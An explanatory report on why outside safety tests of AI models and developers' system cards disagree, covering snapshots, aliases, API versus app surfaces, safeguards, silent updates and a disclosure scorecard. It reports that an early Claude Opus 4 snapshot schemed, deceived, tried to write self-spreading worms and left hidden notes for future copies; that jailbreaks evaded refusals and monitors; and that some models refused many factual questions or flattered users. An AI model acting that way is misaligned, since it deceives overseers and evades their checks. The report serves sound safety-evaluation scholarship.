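# Version, Snapshot and Deployment Mismatches in Outside Safety Testing of AI Models

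## What a safety test result refers to

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights through training and then runs the model on servers, where it turns a user's text into a reply. Developers publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card accompanies a particular release and reports how the model did on the company's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, puts that model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and describes the protections OpenAI added in response.

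People outside these companies also test the models. Some are invited to test before release, as the research nonprofit METR and the UK AI Security Institute were with GPT-5. Others test the released product as customers get it, and their results sometimes differ from the developer's account. *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite their safety refusals. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported in October that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children, had found guardrails in that product failing to work as OpenAI had promised.

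In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, judged 63 of 120 answers from GPT-5 harmful, compared with 52 of 120 from its predecessor GPT-4o, Futurism reported. (The difference of eleven answers is small enough that it could be due to chance.) OpenAI replied that the CCDH had used GPT-5 through a programming interface instead of ChatGPT, which has more guardrails, and that the study did not cover an updated GPT-5 model from early October. In that reply, OpenAI disputed that the answers came from the product its customers now use, but did not contest that they were harmful.

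### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks GPT-5 how to grow a bacterium. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes most of what the system did with such a request at launch.

The user's question reaches the model through a surface, which here is either the ChatGPT app or the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. A system prompt usually precedes the user's words. It contains instructions from the provider, or from a company building on the model, and the user seldom sees it. In ChatGPT, a router then picks the model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. The router sends the question to either a fast model, which the card labels gpt-5-main, or a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Once a user hits a usage limit, a "mini" version of either model takes over. An API customer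 skips the router and names a model directly.

Content checks come next. For gpt-5-thinking and its mini version, a fast classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) determines whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second monitor, a reasoning model, determines which category of biological threat a response falls under, if any, and so whether the user may see it. OpenAI runs this system on user messages, calls to external tools and the final output. Between the input and output checks, the model's weights generate the answer. The user may receive that answer, a refusal the model wrote, or nothing because the monitor blocked the response.

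A test result also depends on the account used. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of biological misuse, bans some users, and may hold back output from flagged API users until the monitor has cleared it. It also trained GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. A tester who has spent three weeks asking about bioweapons may therefore be testing a stricter product than a colleague with a new account.

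Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 screened each prompt before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts instead. The API refused flagged prompts unless the customer had turned on a fallback. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Testers who did not search the logs would have attributed another model's answers to Fable 5.

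"Safeguards" covers everything on this path meant to prevent harmful output: refusal training in the weights, the system prompt, classifiers, routing and enforcement against accounts.

### Names for models and versions

The names in a test report or a system card differ a good deal in how much they pin down.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A product name that covers several models and snapshots | GPT-5 |
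| Alias | A name that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time | claude-sonnet-4-5 |
| Snapshot | One fixed version of a model's weights, usually under a dated identifier | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 |
| Checkpoint | A version from development, which the developer may never release | The pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested |
| Surface | The route by which a user reaches the model | The ChatGPT app, or OpenAI's API |
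| Host | The company whose servers run the model, which may not be its developer | Amazon, for Claude models on its Bedrock service |

A model name's format doesn't reliably indicate whether the name refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias that can move. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company used to put a date in each snapshot's identifier and offer a shorter alias without one. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, it dropped the date from snapshot identifiers. So claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, even though claude-sonnet-4-5, which has the same format, is an alias that can move. A family and an alias can also share a name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, but a developer who requests "gpt-5.6" from the API gets Sol.

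### What can change while the name stays

Even a snapshot fixes only part of the system that turns a prompt into a response. Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier will stay constant for its lifetime, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next piece of text from the model's probabilities) can change. If a model starts to behave differently under the same identifier, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an update to these components.

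A product name in an app does not identify a fixed configuration. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company changed the configurations of GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking in early 2026 without renaming either model. In January, it rewrote the system prompt behind Instant's default personality and cut the time that Thinking spends reasoning at two settings. It also cut the time at a third setting by accident, and restored it on February 4.

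Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes of this kind into three layers:

- Model-layer changes alter the weights. They include further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another, usually larger one) and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes them cheaper to run).
- System-layer changes leave the weights alone and alter what surrounds them: system prompts, classifiers, routing, access to tools and documents, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces for the model. Both GPT-5.2 changes belong here.
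- Surface-layer changes include differences between the chatbot and the API, and the substitution of one model for another in mid-session. ChatGPT does the latter when a paying customer reaches the rate limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini takes over.

The surface layer fits this scheme a little awkwardly, since an app and an API can differ without anyone having changed anything. It is still useful for comparing two tests, because it explains how two people can test "the same model" on the same afternoon and get different systems. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it affects behaviour and no public notice ties it to a named version and date. They also observe that current regulation applies mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen at the other two.

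### One result, one combination

A test result describes one snapshot, on one surface, from one host, behind one set of safeguards, on one date. People usually draw a claim from it about a whole model family, such as "GPT-5 is less safe than GPT-4o". That claim needs an argument that the other combinations would have behaved alike, which test reports often leave out.

OpenAI's point about dates in the CCDH dispute has support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model that, by the company's own measure, cut undesired responses in conversations about mental distress by 65 to 80%. The product was still called GPT-5 after the update, so a result from before that date is weak evidence about the app after it. But OpenAI made its launch claims for GPT-5 in August, and an October fix does not support them. The remark about the API also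 does not show how the app would have done on the same prompts. Finding out would require a matched re-test, which repeats the test and changes only one of snapshot, surface, host or date.

Developers' own results depend just as much on test conditions. OpenAI ran the dangerous-capability tests in the GPT-5 card at a higher verbosity setting than the API then offered, so an outsider could not have reproduced them even with the same snapshot. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. None of the nine providers whose disclosures Abraham and Bucknall scored offers a chain of custody, meaning a link outsiders can check between the version in a safety document and the version on the servers.

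### Claims about a model and claims about a system

Some findings that seem to contradict each other concern different objects. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, a study of four chatbots from McGill University, start from the observation that a vendor deploys one model as two systems: a thin one for developers, through the API, and a fuller one for the public, through the app. (Even that is tidier than practice. They found ChatGPT's app safer than the API, but it was serving different models, so they could not tell what caused the gap.)

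A model claim describes what the weights do, while a system claim describes what gets through to the user. OpenAI makes a model claim when it reports that gpt-5-thinking on its own responded acceptably to 92.1% of a set of hard prompts. The prompts were written by red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with doctorates relevant to biosafety. OpenAI makes a system claim when it says that users cannot cause severe harm by the routes in its threat model when all its safeguards are running.

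Harmful text reaches a user only if the model produces it and every later check misses it. The bare model's 7.9% rate of unsafe responses is therefore compatible with a safe or an unsafe system, depending on the monitors. OpenAI reports that its fast classifier caught 96.0% of biology conversations, and that its reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a test set that included an earlier monitor's misses. Multiplying these rates would not give a valid figure for the whole system, because OpenAI measured them on different material, and because wording that gets past the model may well get past the monitor too. OpenAI also ran the monitor tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat them for GPT-5.

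The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5 shows the distinction between a model and the system around it. Its testers found several jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it has learned to refuse, which overcame gpt-5-thinking's refusals without making it less capable. OpenAI's monitor then flagged the output, so these jailbreaks count against a claim that the model refuses but not against the claim about the system. One further jailbreak evaded every layer and does count against the system. OpenAI answered that it was fixing the vulnerability, and that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost the account. This reply is reasonable for the person who develops the jailbreak, but less so for someone who receives it ready-made. In OpenAI's favor, the institute had access to prototype safeguards and unpublished details of the monitor's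 design, which an ordinary attacker would lack.

Sometimes a developer's reply concerns a system that the testers did not test. OpenAI hired 19 biologists to attack gpt-5-thinking through the API, and in about 380 hours they reported 46 potential jailbreaks, three of which yielded specific and actionable information. OpenAI says the generation monitor would have blocked those three, but the biologists had worked with a prototype of the monitoring system switched on. The biologists' report of dangerous answers and OpenAI's statement that customers would not get them could therefore both be true.

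A single system card can include tests run with safeguards and tests run without them. For the Astra card, OpenAI ran its main harmful-request tests and its jailbreak tests without the production safeguards, but tested behaviour towards under-18s with the protections for that group in place. A red team that jailbreaks the app has therefore not contradicted the jailbreak scores, because those were measured without the app's safeguards.

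Capability findings apply more widely than safeguard findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, of which Fable has the stricter safeguards and is open to the public. If Mythos can write a working software exploit, Fable's weights contain the same ability, but Mythos agreeing to write one is weak evidence of whether Fable's classifiers would let it through. The card is inconsistent about Mythos's safeguards, describing them as more permissive in one place and absent in another. Only the first description fits a product that vetted customers receive.

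A low score can also reflect a model's safeguards rather than its weights. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5, the previous version, a set of graduate-level science questions and let Claude Opus 4.8 answer any that Fable 5's safeguards refused. The score was 93.18%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. When every refusal was counted as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model's rank dropped from second to 94th. The lower score fairly describes what a customer without the fallback would have received, but it isn't evidence that the weights lack the knowledge. The higher score does not measure Fable 5's weights either, because Opus 4.8 supplied some of the answers.

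## Finding out which version the developer's claim describes

When a tester and a developer disagree, the developer's claim is usually a number in a system card. To compare it with the tester's finding, a reader needs to know the model's identifier, whether the developer tested the released snapshot or a development checkpoint, which safeguards were on, and whether outsiders can still call that version. Developers often split these facts between a methods paragraph near the front of the card and notes beside individual results.

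### Reading two system cards

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's card from the same month for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show how much a reader can establish about which version a claim describes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. Only the numbers in the product names changed, so a tester should first check that the card and the model have the same number.

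In one table of results, OpenAI labels its model "gpt-6-astra". Unlike API identifiers such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, that label has no date, so a reader cannot tell from it which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic is more specific, stating that its results come from the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 unless a section specifies otherwise. If the identifier rule Anthropic has used since Claude 4.6 also covers these models, a tester who requests Fable 5.1 by name should get the weights that Anthropic tested.

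Some of the most alarming results come from versions that customers never get. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has no safeguards. It used that version of Mythos 5.1 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. An outsider who repeated the test on Fable 5.1 would be testing a model trained to refuse, so a lower score would not contradict Anthropic's.

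The Astra card has a less clear exception. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tested Astra against 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page to redirect an AI agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", which leaves unclear whether the checkpoint was the released snapshot and which safeguards it included.

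A single difference in setup can change a score substantially. OpenAI tested how often its models caused unintended harm in workplace software, such as an unauthorized purchase, with and without a policy on when the model should ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol had a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. Users get the policy by default. An outside tester who left it out would find a rate for Sol more than twice the developer's 8.0%, although neither side had made a mistake.

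OpenAI removed the standard instructions that all its own products include to prevent deception when it tested for that behavior. ChatGPT includes those instructions, so it is not suitable for checking the results.

Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to learn what the underlying model can do, and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public will experience. In the company's standard harmful-request tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its consumer site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the responses, so a critic and a defender of the model could both cite this card accurately.

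Whether outsiders can repeat a test depends on access. OpenAI promised in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users and through the API and Amazon's cloud. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted customers, so most testers cannot repeat the harmful-request tests on the configuration Anthropic used. Access can also end suddenly. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives took earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market.

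Finally, the card can change after publication. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The same day, it noted that it had updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it in June 2026. Figures in three sections had used the name Mythos instead of Fable, and the card had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. A reader who saved the card on the first day would have attributed some results to the wrong configuration. Anyone who quotes a system card should record the date of their copy.

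### How often outsiders can trace a result

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how much providers disclose about versions and changes. It covers nine companies that serve their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

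The scorecard has 29 questions about versioning, changelogs, differences between the app and the API, model retirement, tracing of safety evaluations, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Hosts get four more. Some questions are worth more than one point, and a provider can score at most 37.

One person did all the scoring, using public documents, ordinary API access and a rubric fixed in advance. Each score has a source and a quoted passage, with more than 270 evidence entries in total. Where current documents were not enough, the rater used archived copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers again, so there is no measure of how often two raters would have agreed. Where every provider scored zero on a question, the team searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

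The mean was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. The ranking deserves little weight. Cohere could earn only 35 points, because two questions concern consumer chatbots, and as a percentage its score is slightly higher than OpenAI's. Meta restricted access to its API during part of the study, which left some of its answers unknown. The counts for individual questions are more useful:

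| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that a customer can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A map from aliases to the snapshots they currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety document that names a snapshot the API can call | 1 of 9, in part |
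| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most providers publish real safety evaluations, and all of them give versions distinct names. What they leave out is the connection between the two.

Changelogs are of limited help. Eight of the nine providers keep one, but these mostly record launches and prices, and only two flag changes that affect safety. Abraham and Bucknall write in their text that four describe changes in the behavior of an existing version, but they count three in their tally. Among the hosts, six score three points out of four and Fireworks AI scores two.

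### Where the chain of custody breaks

Abraham and Bucknall also tried to connect each of the nine providers' most recent safety document to the model on sale. They counted the connection as established only if the document named a unique identifier, the API still accepted that identifier, and the methods were detailed enough for someone else to repeat the evaluation. Each attempt had one of four outcomes: chain established, version unspecified, version inaccessible, or methodology underspecified.

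They found no complete chain. They do not report how many providers fell into each category, but their scores imply that eight of the nine fail at the start, because only Anthropic names a snapshot that customers can call.

GPT-5 illustrates the common failure. OpenAI's system card gives safety scores for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while the API offered dated snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that identified which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI used the labels in the card to show which older model each new one succeeded. A tester could make a sensible guess from the release date but could not confirm it.

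Anthropic comes closest to a complete chain. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company stated that it had evaluated the final released snapshot, and the model's API identifier is fixed. The chain is still incomplete because some dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate risk, but a customer who calls Opus 4.7 may not be able to reproduce it.

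Whether Anthropic deserves a zero on tracing depends on how strictly one reads the question. The scorecard's definition requires that an outsider can use public information to map an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot. That seems possible for much of the Opus 4.7 card. But in explaining the zero, Abraham and Bucknall also ask for a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers now running match those in the evaluation. No provider offers this, and the model name in an API response is only the provider's own statement.

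The looser standard is enough to identify the weights if both sides accept the provider's word about what it serves. A tester who suspects that the provider has changed something without announcing it needs the stricter one.

Replicate, one of the hosts, uses a better identifier. It gives each deployment a content hash, a short code computed from the deployment's contents that changes if they change. Older versions stay available under their own codes. A tester can record the code and later request the same version, but must still trust Replicate to run the version that matches the code.

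Low scores are evidence of missing public information, not of misconduct, and a provider may keep excellent internal records. (Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a change should trigger disclosure, and note that six of the nine providers have terms that may restrict benchmarking.)

### Why tests use early checkpoints and relaxed safeguards

Much of the mismatch between tested and released versions is deliberate. Outside evaluators who test an early checkpoint can find problems while the developer still has time to retrain the model, whereas those who wait for the final snapshot have little chance to change the release. Anthropic gives external evaluators iterations of a model with harmlessness training, iterations without it, or both, and uses their findings when it decides whether to launch.

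Testing with safeguards off is also useful because it gives a better estimate of the worst case. If a classifier blocks a question about a pathogen, the tester learns that the classifier works but not whether the model could have answered. This matters if someone later bypasses the classifier or steals the weights.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would otherwise have interrupted the tests.

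Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but made them less useful.

These findings are harder to compare with later work. A customer who repeated Anthropic's misuse tests on GPT-4o would encounter safeguards that Anthropic did not, and might get fewer harmful answers from identical weights. OpenAI also launched GPT-5 on August 7, before the findings appeared, giving ChatGPT a new default model that the exercise had not covered.

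Later comparisons are harder when a test used an early checkpoint than when it used relaxed safeguards. A developer can switch safeguards off again for a new tester. But if a checkpoint is never released, only the developer can rerun it, and outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of how it differed from the released model.

### Three models from 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, found that it scored 75.7% on them, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again on the first version of the puzzles, and it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one.

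OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every compute setting on sale was smaller than those in the December test. OpenAI had trained the December version on part of the public ARC-AGI training set, but said it had not trained the released version on any of it. It is impossible to tell from these tests how much of the drop of more than 20 points came from the weights and how much from the computing budget.

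A second discrepancy with the same model appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had announced a score above 25% in December. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, got about 10% from the released version. An OpenAI employee said publicly that the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use, and that benchmark results might differ as a result. Epoch pointed to other possible causes, including more computation and better supporting software in OpenAI's test. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. In December, OpenAI had also published a lower score, close to Epoch's, from a run with less computation. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing Epoch's result with OpenAI's most favorable setting.

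Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The score put Meta in second place, but it belonged to what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", not to the weights that people could download. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

Meta confirmed that the earlier entry was a variant optimized for conversation. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. The two rankings used the same site and method, although the voters, their questions and the competing models were not identical. The difference in version is therefore a much more convincing explanation for the gap between results here than it is for o3. Meta's disclosure was accurate but easy to miss beside a headline number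 for "Maverick".

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, received an early snapshot of the third model, Claude Opus 4, before its May 2025 release. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived so often in test scenarios that Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing it, even for internal use. In some scenarios, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading worms or left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

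Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and confirmed that its own staff had seen similar behavior in early snapshots. Those snapshots followed harmful instructions in a system prompt far too readily, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training data. The company said it was confident that later training had largely fixed the problem, but that it had no directly comparable result for the final model.

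Citing Apollo's finding as a description of the released Opus 4 therefore goes beyond the evidence, as does citing Anthropic's reply as proof that the released model would have passed. Anthropic's explanation is plausible and specific, and the company had little to gain by publishing the advice. But running Apollo's scenarios on the final snapshot would have provided much better evidence.

### Mismatches in 2026

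Some mismatches in 2026, such as Claude Fable 5's two scores on the science questions, come from safeguards and settings rather than unreleased checkpoints. Testers could not avoid the problem by using Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that this kept outsiders from evaluating it independently.

Fallback answers were still complicating comparisons in November, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) adds that OpenAI noted that Fable's results excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Unless Astra's score excludes the same nine tasks, the two scores cover different sets of work, and the difference could be larger or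 smaller on a common set.

A developer's own documents can give different figures for the same model. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, had gone beyond its authorized target 48% of the time. The system card gives 55.4% at the maximum reasoning setting for what appears to be the same test. The setting may explain the difference, but a tester trying to reproduce OpenAI's result would first have to choose between the two figures.

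More than one safety document may also cover models with the same name. OpenAI added information about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on September 22. On October 7 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for an "October 2026 update" to the two models. The update's name includes the month but no new version number. Someone who tested "GPT-6 Sol" that autumn would need to know the date of the test, and preferably the snapshot, to choose the right card.

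## Testing through the API or through the consumer app

Companies run the same weights with different instructions, filters and routing rules in the API and in the consumer app. Since late 2025, several research groups have sent the same prompts to both and measured how much the answers differ.

### Safeguards that exist on one surface

The simplest difference is that the app adds a hidden system prompt, which an ordinary API request lacks. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew the update and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. A tester who called that version through the API with no system prompt would probably have missed the effect of that change. OpenAI says system prompts are easy to modify but change a model's output less than further training does.

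The model itself can also differ between the API and the app. At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI listed only the reasoning model and its smaller versions for direct use through the API, while a faster model answered most questions in ChatGPT. Testers who picked one of the listed models were testing a different model from the one most ChatGPT users were talking to.

ChatGPT can also change models during a conversation. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement reposted by Willison (2025). When a chat turns to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT may switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such topics. It chooses the model for each message and tells users which one is active if they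 ask. A tester who selected GPT-4o in the app and wrote as a person in distress could therefore get some answers from GPT-4o and others from GPT-5.

Fallback to smaller models depends on the user's plan and the date. When OpenAI added GPT-5.4 mini to ChatGPT in March 2026, users on the Free and Go plans got it by choosing "Thinking" from the menu, while users on other plans got it as a fallback when they reached the usage limit. On July 6, according to Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT*, OpenAI replaced the model that takes over when users reach the usage limit for GPT-5.5. Users cannot select the replacement, and the change did not affect the API. In September, OpenAI announced in its ChatGPT release notes that two paid plans would no longer switch to a smaller voice model at the limit.

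Long tests are especially likely to reach such limits. *Issue: Silent model downgrade / incorrect model routing*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that ChatGPT's debug panel showed a request for GPT-5.6 Thinking going to GPT-5.5 mini. Nobody has verified this report, but a tester can save the same kind of evidence.

Age settings are also part of the app. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI described a system under development to predict whether a user is over or under 18 and automatically direct users it identifies as minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. Testers cannot check whether that version works by calling the underlying model through the API.

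Account enforcement exists on both the API and the consumer app, as OpenAI's treatment of flagged API users shows. It can be temporary, because OpenAI restores a suspended user's access if it finds no policy violations. A tester may therefore lose access during a study and get it back later.

The API also has settings that the app lacks. Customers write their own system prompts and can often choose how long the model reasons. Google's Gemini API lets them loosen or tighten some content filters, so two API tests may run at different levels of protection. OpenAI trains its models to obey its own system messages over a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions over the user's. That should prevent customers from removing the model's guardrails just by telling it to drop them, though OpenAI reported that GPT-5's fast model had become worse at following this order of priority.

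A restriction that a company adds to its consumer app may be missing from its API. In 2024, after investigations by the nonprofit AI Forensics and a request for information from the European Commission, Microsoft and Google made their chatbots refuse questions about elections. Romano, Stanusch and colleagues found in *Chatbots* that Gemini's web version blocked 98% of their election prompts. Google had not added the same safeguards to the API version. The filter was separate from the model, so adding it to the website did not affect products that developers built on the API. Someone who tested for the new restriction through the API would have wrongly concluded that Google had not added one.

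### Seven systems on nine benchmarks

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven systems through both the API and the chatbot interface between March and May 2026. The systems were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash on fast and thinking settings.

Six of the nine benchmarks test general abilities such as school mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge. The other three are closer to safety:

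- BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when a question does not give enough information.
- AA-Omniscience asks expert-level factual questions.
- AITA uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. Each post has a twin that tells the same story from the other side. A model that clears both narrators is agreeing with whoever is speaking, which counts as sycophancy.

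The team used 858 questions from the six general benchmarks, 200 each from BBQ and AA-Omniscience, and 100 pairs of AITA posts. It ran every prompt five times on each surface. The software opened a new chat for each prompt, waited until every API and app session was ready, and then submitted the prompt to all of them within seconds, so an update between the two tests is very unlikely to explain a difference. The researchers turned off memory, personalization and tools. They could not turn off Gemini's web search, so they asked Gemini on both surfaces not to use it.

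Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the app, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). The apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the apps, compared with 96.9% through the API.

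The gap varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.3 points on a set of science questions, which could have been chance, and 11.9 points on AITA. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided sycophancy in 72.6% of the pairs through the API but only 44.2% in the app. Some gaps went the other way. GPT-5.3 Instant scored higher in the app on BBQ and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The average gap of three or four points is therefore a poor guide to any particular safety result.

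Testing through the app instead of the API also changed how the systems ranked. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems both ways on each benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The mean was 0.52. The rankings differed partly because modern models score almost the same on older tests. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, all seven scored between about 92 and 96%, and the correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12 to 63%, it was 0.96.

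Some of the reversals would matter in a dispute. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). A claim that the newer model relies less on stereotypes would therefore hold only in the API tests.

Wang and colleagues also write that switching between the API and the app can lower performance as much as going back a full model version, which overstates their evidence. Through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, about as much as GPT-5.4 Thinking differed between the API and the app. The comparison shows that the gap between API and app is large, but going back a version would usually have raised the score, because the older model did better on eight of the nine benchmarks.

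### Why the cause of the gap is unknown

If hidden instructions caused the gap, adding them to API requests should close it. Wang and colleagues tried this with copies of the apps' system prompts that were circulating publicly, for five systems on all nine benchmarks. The mean absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, a change well within chance. (Averaging the 45 gaps in the paper's detailed table gives 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so the published means must come from a different calculation. The conclusion is the same.)

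The copied prompts changed the API models' scores, but often moved them away from the app's. On AITA, GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 84.8% to 73.4%, close to the app's 75.6%, which suggests that the prompt explains much of that gap. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79.2% to 88.0%, further from the app's 68.1%. On HellaSwag, the copied prompt cut GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the app scored 91.3%. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment does not rule out the real prompts as a cause of the differences between the API and the app. It does show that pasting a leaked system prompt into the API is not a reliable substitute for testing the app.

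Changing the randomness of the model's word choice made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the reasoning budget mattered in one of eight tests. But the researchers varied these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, so the settings could still explain the much larger gaps on AITA.

The app and the API may also have run different weights. Companies do not generally reveal which snapshot an app uses, so Wang and colleagues matched each app to the closest API identifier using documentation, the model names on screen and public release information. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the match was only an alias, gpt-5.3-chat-latest. GPT-5.4 Thinking had a dated API snapshot, but nothing in ChatGPT confirmed that the app used it. The app might also have sent some accounts or requests to other variants as part of an experiment. The team found no significant effect of account or request assignment,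 but could not see how the companies routed requests internally.

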